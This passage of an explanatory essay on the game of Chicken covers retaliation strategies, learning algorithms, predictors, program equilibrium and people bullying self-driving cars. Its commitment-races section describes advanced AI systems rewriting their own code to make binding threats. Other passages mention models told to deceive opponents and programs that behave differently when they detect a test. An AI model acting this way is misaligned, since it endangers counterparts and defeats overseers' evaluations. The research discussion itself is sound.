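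Forgiveness can end such feuds without removing the deterrent. If a retaliator punishes only with probability *p*, an opponent who goes straight once gains half a point in that round but expects to lose 1.5*pδ* in the next. Cooperation remains the opponent's best choice if *p* is at least 1/(3*δ*). With a discount factor of 0.9, a retaliator could ignore just over 60% of offences and still deter them. But forgiveness also raises a bully's payoff, so it suits a setting where accidents are common and bullies are rare.

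Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, limits punishment in another way. His retaliating strategies track how much the opponent has gained by breaking the agreed pattern, and punish until the opponent's losses cancel that gain. In Chicken, one round of punishment is enough. Against a bully, the retaliator alternates between swerving and crashing. With the standard payoffs, it averages 1.25, a little better than Godfather, and the bully averages 2.25, less than it would earn by cooperating.

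Retaliators also need accurate estimates of their opponents' payoffs. Crandall tested this with eight algorithms in 50 randomly generated games with payoffs between 0 and 1. When the algorithms' estimates of each other's payoffs had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average payoffs of both Godfather and Bully fell substantially. This can happen to Bully because, with the standard payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, its opponent gets only 0.2 more from yielding than from crashing. Independent errors with the same standard deviation would make Bully rank these two payoffs in the wrong order about one time in six.

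No punishment can deter a bully that never learns, and a retaliator cannot easily tell such a bully from one that is about to give in. Crandall proves more generally that no algorithm can guarantee low *disappointment* against an unknown opponent. Disappointment is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned by following its best available strategy throughout, allowing for how the opponent would have reacted. The opponent might, for example, cooperate forever only with a player that opens with one particular sequence of 100 moves, which nobody could guess.

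One response is to retaliate for a limited time. In one version that Crandall tested, an algorithm called Manipulator plays Godfather for 150 rounds, then switches to learning a best response if its payoffs are lower than expected. This limits its losses against a stubborn bully, but a bully that holds out for 150 rounds then faces an opponent that adapts to it for the rest of the match.

### Copying a more successful opponent

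In the market experiment described earlier, the program that resisted human players copied whichever firm had just earned more. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, showed that in many two-player games hardly any strategy can beat a similar rule called *imitate-if-better*. A player using this rule copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own.

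In Chicken, a bully gains a two-point lead the first time it goes straight against an imitator that swerves. The imitator then copies the bully, and they crash every round as long as the bully keeps going straight. If the bully swerves, it loses its lead, and the imitator keeps going straight because it just earned more than the bully. The bully's lead therefore never exceeds two points.

An opponent can exploit an imitator indefinitely only in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, where every action loses to another. The opponent plays paper against the imitator's rock, then scissors when the imitator copies paper, and so wins every round. No such cycle is possible with only two actions. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) extended the result to a wider class of copying rules. In Chicken, tit-for-tat, and therefore Godfather, can never fall behind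 by more than one round's payoff difference, because an opponent must concede a round before it can win another.

"Unbeatable" refers to the gap between the two players' scores, not how much either earns. An imitator would earn more against a bully by yielding. Likewise, the retaliator that enters a population of bullies and responsive agents has the lowest average score in the population, even though no opponent outscores it by more than two points over a whole match.

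A patient opponent that cares about its own earnings will not provoke an imitator, because one attack brings half a point and then limits the attacker to 1.5 per round for the rest of the match. But imitators are even worse at handling mistakes than Godfather, because a single mistake permanently ends cooperation between two of them. If both are swerving and one goes straight by accident, the other copies it. The first has no reason to change, because its opponent did not earn more, so both crash in every round. If one of them later swerves by accident, it sees the other earn more and goes straight again.

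### Algorithms that bully first and compromise later

Before a match, Crandall's own algorithm, S++, uses the payoff table to compute a set of simple strategies, which he calls experts. The set includes both leaders and followers, so S++ is not committed to one role. Leaders aim for a particular pattern of play and punish an opponent that profits from breaking it. Followers go along with a pattern, learn a best response or play for the security level.

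S++ estimates how much each expert could earn if things went well. It also keeps an *aspiration level*, the average payoff that it currently considers achievable, and it normally uses only experts that could earn at least that much. The aspiration level starts at the highest estimate for any expert. After using an expert for *n* rounds with an average payoff of *R*, S++ updates it as follows:

new aspiration = 0.99ⁿ × old aspiration + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × *R*.

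S++ therefore starts with a high aspiration level and lowers it when its payoffs fall short. With the standard payoffs, if the aspiration level started at 3.5 and every round ended in a crash, it would fall to 3, low enough to allow mutual swerving, after about 22 rounds. It would reach 1.5, the payoff from yielding, after about 160 rounds. S++ also has a safety rule. If its total payoff falls too far below what the security level would have given it, it plays the strategy that guarantees that level, which in Chicken is swerving.

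In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) tested S++ in Chicken. Two copies of S++ first try to bully each other, then turn to fair strategies when that fails. S++ successfully bullies a reinforcement learner, but learns to yield to Bully. It therefore avoids the endless crashes that two bullies would otherwise have, but it does not protect against a bully that holds out longer, and it exploits learners that adapt to it.

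The same researchers compared 25 algorithms across the full range of two-player, two-action games. The table gives the ranks of three of the algorithms in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, in that order. In the simulated evolution, algorithms that earned more became more common.

| Algorithm | Average payoff | Worst-case score | Simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
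| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Godfather | 11, 14, 22 | 11, 16, 23 | 8, 8, 22 |

Bully's average rank improved in longer matches, which give learners time to adapt to it, and it tied for first place at 50,000 rounds. Its worst-case rank fell to 20th. Godfather dropped to 22nd on average payoff, and Crandall and colleagues say strategies like it do poorly in the long run because they don't adapt. These ranks cover many games besides Chicken and depend on which algorithms took part. Still, they show that bullies can survive evolution when many of the other players are learners.

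S++ can also take a long time to stop bullying. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had 58 people play four games of at least 50 rounds against each other and against algorithms, without knowing which kind of opponent they faced. Pairs of S++ earned more than pairs of people over the four games, but their lead was less clear in Chicken. Some pairs of S++ had still not settled on mutual swerving after 50 rounds, which would be far too slow if crashes were dangerous.

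Communication can shorten the dispute. Crandall and colleagues created S# by giving S++ a set of phrases for proposals, threats and comments, and letting it consider its partner's proposals when choosing an expert. In a study with 66 participants, who played Chicken and two other games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# made more threats and gave less praise than people did. It was also more reliable, since it usually did what it had proposed and rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established. Many of the human players did abandon cooperation, and almost all of those who did earned less as a result.

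## Agents that can predict each other's choices

Messages helped S# and its partners because each could learn what the other planned to do. Some agents can learn this in other ways, such as reading an opponent's code or running a copy of it. In Chicken, however, an agent that predicts its opponent and responds sensibly can do worse than one that can't predict.

### Why the better predictor follows

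Suppose B has a copy of A's program, which always goes straight. B runs the copy, sees that A will go straight, and swerves, so A gets 3.5 without having to announce its commitment.

A is the leader because B's choice depends on A's, while A's doesn't depend on B's. This holds regardless of who acts first, so A would still be the leader if B locked in its swerve on Monday and A went straight on Tuesday. If B could not predict A and both sides knew it, they would be playing the simultaneous game, where each gets 2.25 in the mixed equilibrium. That is three quarters of a point more than B gets when it can predict A.

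The prediction need not be perfect. Suppose B predicts A's action correctly with probability *r* and makes the best response to its prediction. A can then expect

- 3.5*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 2.5*r* from going straight, and
- 1.5*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 1.5*r* from swerving.

A does better by going straight whenever *r* is above one half, so A has a reason to bully any opponent that predicts even slightly better than chance.

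A player who moves last can still lead. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and a player called Alice sees its move before making her own. Before moving, the predictor works out how Alice would react to each of its possible moves, then picks the one that gives it the highest payoff. The table shows the outcome of each of Alice's four possible policies under the standard payoffs.

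| Alice's policy | What the predictor does | Alice earns | Predictor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Goes straight | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Do the opposite of the predictor | Goes straight | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Copy the predictor | Swerves | 3 | 3 |
| Always go straight | Swerves | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Once Alice has seen the predictor's move, her best response is always to do the opposite, yet this strategy earns her as little as always swerving. Backward induction ruled out a second driver's plan to go straight regardless, because that driver would abandon the plan when the time came. Against a predictor, the plan can work, because the predictor foresees that Alice will go straight and swerves, so she never has to crash. But she must really be willing to go straight, since the predictor would also foresee her losing her nerve.

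### The commitment races problem

If agents benefit from being predictable and stubborn, each has a reason to become stubborn before the other does. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this incentive could lead intelligent agents into disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat they believe unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

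Kokotajlo uses "first" to describe how little an agent has learned about the others when it commits, not when it commits by the clock. Each agent gradually learns about the others as it thinks, and it gives way to any commitments it has discovered by the time it decides. An agent that commits before thinking about its opponent doesn't give way, because it hasn't discovered any commitments.

If agent A looks before committing, it can avoid a crash by yielding when B has already committed to going straight, and it can commit itself when B hasn't. But if B can predict that A will look and then yield, B has every reason to commit. Choosing whether to commit blindly or look first is therefore another game of Chicken, in which two agents that both look first at least have a chance to agree to swerve. With the standard payoffs, committing blindly is the better choice if the other agent is less than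 50% likely to do the same, but an agent that has avoided thinking about its opponent will have trouble estimating that probability.

Agents that commit early also know less about everything else. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. They use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain, and each counts it as bullying if the other demands more than its own formula allows. When they meet years later, they end up at war. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the first system's formula gives itself 55 while the second's gives itself 50. Their claims add up to 105, so each sees the other as a bully, although both intended only to defend themselves.

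People don't often make and carry out extreme threats, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might do so more often. A program could bind itself by changing its own code, which would make its threats easier to believe. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against and less restrained by concern for reputation. He compares this with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but could not carry out the threat. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

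### Refusing to reward a commitment

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a race happens only if agents behave foolishly when they meet an opponent that seems committed. His example is a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if they can't agree. If Yudkowsky considers $5 fair and the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by insisting on more than $5.

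The same rule works in Chicken. With the standard payoffs, committing to go straight earns less than mutual swerving if the opponent yields less than 80% of the time. An agent that swerves with cooperative drivers but yields to committed ones only 79% of the time gives a selfish driver no reason to commit. If a bully commits anyway, the agent averages about 1.4 instead of the 1.5 it would get by always yielding. With a crash payoff of −100, the agent needs to refuse to yield only about once in 200 encounters, but the crashes lower its average payoff against a bully by about half a point.

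This is a form of retaliation, but it limits the damage from disagreements about fairness. The agent accepts most demands it considers slightly unfair, so they don't lead to permanent conflict. However, it must carry out its refusals even when the opponent has already committed and yielding would leave the agent better off. A participant in the discussion who had worked on the problem since 2009 said nobody knew how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general method of making decisions. Yudkowsky agreed that he was describing properties a solution should have and had no way to derive one.

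Kokotajlo answered that commitments to resist bullying are subject to the same race. An agent wants to commit to resisting before it learns what others have committed to, because once it knows that a bully will never back down, resisting can only hurt it. Another participant pointed out that bullies can reason the same way as their victims. A bully that expects to lose bargaining power by compromising may commit never to compromise, even with agents that punish it. An agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited, since nobody profits from threatening it, but it may still crash into opponents that committed before they knew it wouldn't give in.

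Others doubted that agents would often make such extreme commitments. An agent that truly binds itself can't use anything it learns later, so it should be far more reluctant to commit than a person whose promises are easy to break. Kokotajlo accepted that agents would weigh this loss against the benefit of committing early. But each agent gains by committing earlier than would be best for the group.

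Another suggestion was that an agent could refuse to predict its opponent by not running a copy of it, much as Schelling's player can resist a threat by being out of reach. But such an agent also acts on a guess made in advance, which Kokotajlo pointed out is a kind of commitment. If both drivers wrongly guess that the other will swerve, they still crash.

In later comments, Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic. Bullying benefits the bully only if enough opponents give in, so an agent that expects many opponents to resist has a reason not to try it. He also argued that neither people nor AI systems normally start out caring only about consequences, and that both may inherit habits of resisting exploitation. He expected advanced AI systems to handle these conflicts better than people do, but still considered the risk large enough to make it one of his main priorities.

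### Does it help to choose a policy in advance?

One response to the problem is *updatelessness*. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if another action would now give it a higher payoff. It can still respond to what it learns, but only in ways its policy specified from the start. In the game against the predictor, an updateless Alice goes straight even after seeing the predictor go straight. This makes her the leader, provided the predictor swerves when it foresees that she will do this.

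Macé and colleagues consider what happens if some predictors are "crazy" and go straight whatever Alice's policy is. In their version, Alice gets 0 if she wins, −1 if she yields and −10 if they crash. Let *c* be the probability that the predictor is crazy. A policy of always going straight gives her −10*c* on average, and a policy of yielding to a predictor that goes straight gives her −1, so she should be prepared to yield if *c* is above 10%. With the standard payoffs the threshold is 80%, and with a crash payoff of −100 it is about 2%. In a dangerous game, an updateless agent should give up trying to lead if it suspects that even a small proportion of its opponents are unconditional bullies.

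Alice might also choose her policy before she has thought of crazy predictors, and think of them only when she sees the predictor go straight. A closed-minded Alice ignores the possibility and keeps her old policy, so she crashes if the predictor is crazy. An open-minded Alice works out what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start and switches to the policy that would have been best. If she decides on 50%, always going straight has an expected payoff of −5, so she swerves.

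But an ordinary predictor can foresee this too, so it goes straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors. She then yields to an opponent that would have yielded to her. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the policy that currently looks best and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer the open-minded version, even though opponents will sometimes exploit it, because an agent that never reconsiders may act on badly mistaken beliefs about the world.

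Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents face an unavoidable tradeoff when learning about an opponent. Learning helps an agent avoid crashes, but letting its choice depend on what it learns gives the opponent a way to influence that choice. Critics replied that an updateless agent never has reason to avoid information, because it can always ignore what it learns. Soto agreed, but the agent must still decide in advance which information it will act on, and it may decide wrongly because it doesn't yet know what the information is.

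One critic also doubted that updateless agents could race to commit at all. The critic argued that a program's code already determines its output, so an agent calculating its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do, and neither agent decides first. Soto replied that neither agent knows its own output until it has finished calculating. Until then, an agent may believe that going straight would make its opponent more likely to swerve, perhaps because the opponent is running a rough simulation of it. It can then stop calculating early and go straight, but it will have thought less about whether this is wise.

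According to Soto, two agents can avoid conflict by working out a joint plan if both start out thinking that the other will probably cooperate and that it is safe to learn more. But an AI system might have to decide whether to pursue such a plan early on, while some of its initial beliefs are still badly wrong. Soto suggests that developers who saw a system about to make a rash commitment could first teach it about safer options, such as agreements that leave neither side worse off however the bargaining turns out.

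### Hutter's experiment with transparent learners

These arguments are about hypothetical agents, but Hutter tested a simple version with learning programs in 2020. Two programs played single rounds of Chicken and adjusted their strategies after each one. Each got 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40.

Each learner could choose its action by predicting what its opponent would do against it. This could go on forever, because the opponent might be predicting the learner in turn. Hutter therefore required each learner to act without predicting at least once in a thousand times, which guarantees that every chain of predictions ends. Four probabilities made up a learner's strategy:

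- how often it predicted its opponent,
- how often it swerved when it did not predict,
- how often it swerved after predicting a swerve, and
- how often it swerved after predicting that the opponent would go straight.

Two naive learners always ended with one going straight and the other yielding, and they earned 20 on average. Small differences in their starting strategies decided which one won. Hutter then tried LOLA and SOS, the shaping methods described earlier. A shaper looks further ahead when it assumes its opponent has a higher learning rate. The table shows what LOLA learners with four assumed rates earned after 1,000 updates, averaged over 100 runs. Every learner's actual learning rate was 1.

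| Learner's assumed rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Looking a moderate distance ahead worked best. Learners with a rate of 3 usually beat those with a rate of 1 and almost always beat those with rates of 10 and 30. Hutter suggests that looking too far ahead fails because the learner assumes its opponent will keep learning in the same direction, and this assumption becomes less accurate the further ahead the learner looks.

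The winners' strategies fit the argument that prediction can be a disadvantage. When an SOS learner with a rate of 3 met one with a rate of 1, the first learned to stop predicting and go straight. Its opponent yielded every time and earned 0. Hutter compares the first learner's strategy to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

When both learners looked equally far ahead, the result depended on how they calculated their updates. With exact calculations, two LOLA learners most often swerved together at some intermediate rates, while two SOS learners fell into one of the unequal outcomes at every rate. With the simpler approximations that the inventors of LOLA and SOS had proposed, both methods crashed at high rates, even though SOS was designed to prevent this. SOS ensures that an update never opposes the one a learner would make if it expected its opponent to take a learning step.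 When both learners are going straight, each expects the other to start swerving, so this safeguard does not push either one to swerve.

Hutter also considered what a designer should do when entering a learner without knowing the opponent. In Chicken, a rate of 3 was the best choice against every opponent, within statistical error. If both designers choose it, their learners average about 21, hardly better than naive learners and far below the 30 for mutual swerving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learners with the same rate earned 29.8, close to the 30 for mutual cooperation, while naive learners attacked each other and earned 10. The learners' ability to predict each other solved the problem of trust in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not settle which of them should yield in Chicken.

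Memory helped the learners cooperate more than prediction did. When they played repeated Chicken and could react to the previous round, they swerved together more often across a wide range of assumed rates. A learner that plays only one round cannot punish an attack.

### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers have also studied programs that read each other's code instead of learning to predict each other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before choosing an action, and the two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

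In the simplest example, a program for playing Chicken swerves if its opponent's code is identical to its own and goes straight otherwise. If both drivers submit this program, both swerve and get 3. A driver who submits anything else faces an opponent that goes straight, and so gets at most 1.5. Mutual swerving is therefore an equilibrium here, although it is not one in an ordinary single round.

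The bully's outcome remains an equilibrium too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium of the ordinary game in which players don't randomise remains an equilibrium, however much the programs can see of each other. In Chicken, one driver can submit a program that always goes straight, and the other can do no better than submit one that always swerves. Letting programs read each other's code adds a fair equilibrium without removing the unfair ones, so the players still have to settle on one.

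Programs that require identical code are fragile, because a trivial difference stops them from cooperating. DupocBot, a program that Duclaux and colleagues analyse, instead searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and attacks if it can't find one within a fixed length. If the length limit is high enough, two copies will both find a proof and cooperate, even though each is searching for a proof about the other's search. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so two copies would also swerve together in Chicken.

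Against a program that always attacks, DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it attacks too and they crash. DupocBot is therefore a retaliator, and a driver whose opponent has already submitted a bully would do better to submit a different program.

Duclaux and colleagues also settle an open question about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will attack. When both have the same length limit, DupocBot attacks and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "attack" turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions, and DupocBot never cooperates with an attacker. In Chicken, DupocBot, which requires proof of cooperation, would get 3.5, while CupodBot, which cooperates by default, would get 1.5. Both programs would cooperate with a copy of DupocBot or with a program that always cooperates.

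The fair equilibrium also depends on opponents being able to notice changes to a program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can secretly change what their programs do, the only equilibrium outcomes left are those of the ordinary game. In Chicken, leaving randomising aside, those are the two in which one player swerves and the other doesn't. Testing a program from outside may not reveal such changes, because a program that can distinguish a test from the real game could behave differently during the test. In experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation increased as programs could see more of each other. Greater visibility should help fair programs in Chicken too, but it would also let an opponent see that a bully will not swerve.

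Proof searches are hard to apply to complicated programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. It also describes a folk theorem for program games, under which conditional programs can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its security level. In Chicken, these pairs include 3 for each player, but also 3.5 for one and 1.5 for the other.

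Language models can already often predict what a program will do by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. If an opponent in Chicken predicted a bully's action with 88% accuracy and acted on its prediction, the bully's average payoff would be 3.2, more than it would get if both players swerved. In practice, a program that always goes straight would be much easier to predict than most of the strategies in the test.

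Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, the copies revised their programs after seeing their opponent's previous code. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit opponents most often but did not do much better than those opponents. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that, they relied mainly on the history of play, and the models adapted to their opponents by rewriting the programs between stages.

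In a simulated evolution based on these results, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting population. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not test Chicken, where a model that reads its opponent's code might find that the code is a single instruction to go straight, and would have to choose between yielding and crashing.

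## Self-driving cars that always yield

People can predict that a self-driving car will stop when someone steps in front of it, even if they haven't read its code. Its makers advertise that it avoids collisions, and a person who has seen one stop can expect the next one to stop too. The car is a responsive agent because it drives on when its path is clear and brakes when it isn't, and it does so more dependably than most human drivers.

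The safety rule commits the car to swerving. The makers fix the rule in advance, other people know about it, and the car can't drop it during an encounter. Anyone who meets such a car can therefore go first without risking a crash. If enough people do this, the car may hardly move, which robotics researchers call the *freezing robot problem*.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a crosswalk as a game of Chicken in which the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in the model yielded to a human driver but went first when Millard-Ball replaced the driver with a self-driving car.

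A pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision than a driver does, and self-driving cars don't change this. Millard-Ball explains in his summary of his paper, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that pedestrians often give way even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car will be neither, so a collision is less likely.

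Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, give an example with numbers. A pedestrian loses 1 by waiting, gains 1 by crossing in front of a car that stops, and loses 1,000 if the car doesn't stop. If the car stops with probability *p*, crossing is worth

*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001*p* − 1,000.

Crossing is better than waiting only if *p*, the probability that the driver stops, is above 99.8%, so the pedestrian should wait if more than about one driver in 500 would fail to stop. Careful drivers benefit too, because pedestrians can't tell them from careless ones and so wait for both. A self-driving car loses this advantage if pedestrians know it always stops.

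Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would cross wherever they liked and that self-driving cars would be slow in dense city centres, which might put people off using them. He also expected the cars to exploit one another by cutting in front, since the other car was sure to brake. Planners could fence off the pavements to keep traffic moving, but he also saw a chance to give more streets over to people on foot.

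The model makes the strong assumptions that the car has room to stop and that people can recognise it as self-driving. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that recognition may be hard while few such cars are on the road. Today's robotaxis are easier to recognise because they carry conspicuous sensors on their roofs. People also don't cross streets exactly as game theory predicts. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and found that the behaviour of 32 pairs varied widely and did not match the Nash equilibrium.

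### A car that punishes bullies with delay

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a car could discourage bullying without threatening a crash. Their co-author Michael Littman had helped to create Bully and Godfather. The team recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play an online game. The person's car and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. In each of 20 rounds, the car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. This was the person's car in half the rounds. A round paid 13 cents, minus 1 cent for every two seconds the person took to cross.

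In the control group, the car was cautious. It waited when the person had the right of way. When the car had the right of way, it started to cross but backed off if the person drove onto the bridge anyway. The researchers counted it as bullying when the person made the car back off in this way or blocked it until the 26-second round ran out.

The other group met a car that played tit-for-tat. It behaved exactly like the cautious car until the person bullied it, and then it punished the person in the next round. On the bridge, Godfather's kind of punishment would mean blocking the person indefinitely, and the car would never get across either. Cooper and colleagues used a milder method that they call *Stackelberg punishment*, in which the car earns as much as it can while capping what the person can earn:

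maximise *V*(car) over the car's plans *π*, subject to *V*(person) ≤ *θ*.

Each *V* is an expected payoff when the car follows plan *π* and the person makes the best response, and *θ* is the cap. Without the cap, the car would be an ordinary Stackelberg leader, and its best plan would be to bully the person by crossing first every time. With a cap below 10 cents, the car still crosses first but drives slowly on the bridge. The experiment set the cap at 2 cents. To keep the person's payoff within that cap, the round had to last at least 22 seconds, and the car blocked the bridge for 18 seconds.

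This punishment was large compared with the gain from bullying. In the simplified game the researchers used for their calculations, the person earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second. Bullying therefore earned the person about 2 extra cents, while the punishment cost them 8 to 10. Punishing also cost the car money, since on the same scale it could earn at most 4 cents in a round when it blocked the bridge for 18 seconds.

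| | Car that always backed off | Car that punished |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied once and then stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

Nobody in the control group who bullied the car stopped after one round, whereas 14 of the 31 people who bullied it in the other group did. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0016). Most of the 17 who bullied again gave up after a few more rounds. People in the control group tended to bully at every opportunity once they found it worked, and one described the car as "completely submissive". The ratings show that many of them knew they were being unfair. Punishing people did not make the car seem much less fair, although it had deliberately wasted their time.

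The car also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout each round of punishment. Cooper and colleagues had noticed informally that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did. But everyone the car punished also heard the horn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment. Participants' comments suggest that the lost time mattered more than the honking. One wrote that whatever they gained by barging through, they quickly lost in the next round.

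Participants were playing a computer game for a few cents, so they had no fear of injury. More importantly, each participant met the same car 20 times in a row, so the car could retaliate in the next round. A driver who cuts off a robotaxi may never meet that car again. The calculation is also hard to scale up. Even with only 16 possible arrangements of the two cars, the researchers had to search a tree of more than 2.6 million positions, and they know of no efficient method for games in which both sides move at once or chance plays a part.

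### Intentions and simulated streets

Before most drivers had seen a self-driving car, some were already saying they would exploit them. The London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear ran focus groups and, according to Experientia's *Study says aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey*, surveyed about 12,000 people in 11 European countries. "You're going to mug them right off," one British participant said, according to GeekWire.

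In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022), Ma and Zhang showed recorded traffic scenes to 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers, told them which cars were automated, and asked what they would do. Only the aggressive drivers were significantly more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver. However, the three groups' reactions to automation did not differ significantly from one another, so the study is weak evidence that only aggressive drivers would behave this way. The drivers also only said what they would do, and faced no consequences for their answers.

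Şahin and colleagues had people act on their decisions in virtual reality. The 36 participants delivered pizzas on foot. They could either wait for the traffic to pass or cross through a small gap, in front of a car that was automated or had a human driver. Crossing early could earn a bonus. In some trials a police officer stood nearby, and participants the officer caught got no points.

Participants could also gesture to a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. This let the researchers make a second comparison, using only trials in which participants faced the same risk from both kinds of car. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant crossed.

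| Condition | Human driver might not stop | Equal risk from both kinds of car |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 26% | 72% |
| Automated car | 73% | 71% |
| Nobody else present | 38% | 81% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% | 73% |
| Police officer present | 16% | 36% |

When participants didn't know whether a human driver would stop, they were almost three times as likely to cross in front of an automated car as in front of a human-driven one. The difference disappeared when the risk was equal. This supports Millard-Ball's explanation that people take advantage of the car's reliability, and there is no sign that they treat a machine worse because it is a machine. But the equal-risk comparison leaves out about two fifths of the trials, and participants only lost points in a virtual collision.

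### What happens in real traffic

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It uses recordings made by the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company. In these recordings, human drivers cut in front of the Waymo 706 times and in front of another human driver nearby 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Comparing only cars travelling at similar speeds gave figures of 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

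A two-metre difference fits the idea that drivers exploit the cars, but there are other explanations. Waymos leave more space ahead of them, which makes it easier to cut in. Drivers may also have learned, correctly, that a Waymo brakes smoothly, so a smaller gap is safe. But gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of Waymos than in front of human drivers (9.1% against 14.4%). Drivers who cut in front of Waymos were also typically going about 7 km/h faster than the car behind them, compared with about 4 km/h in front of human drivers, and a car that is pulling away needs less room. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the higher speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to give way, but the recordings can't show what drivers expected.

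Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled field test in the Netherlands, described in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*. They had 18 people drive their own cars around an ordinary car and one that only appeared to drive itself. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car when they could recognise it as such, and merged closer in front of it after overtaking.

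The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) analysed almost 30,000 sequences in which a pedestrian and a vehicle came dangerously close. The pedestrian gave way in 46% of encounters with automated vehicles and 37% of those with human drivers. This partly contradicts a simple version of Millard-Ball's prediction, but the sample includes only encounters that had already become dangerous, so it doesn't show how often people step out confidently in front of a car that has plenty of time to stop. The survey in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* also found pedestrians more cautious around automated vehicles in most of the situations it described. People may need time to learn that they can safely bully automated vehicles.

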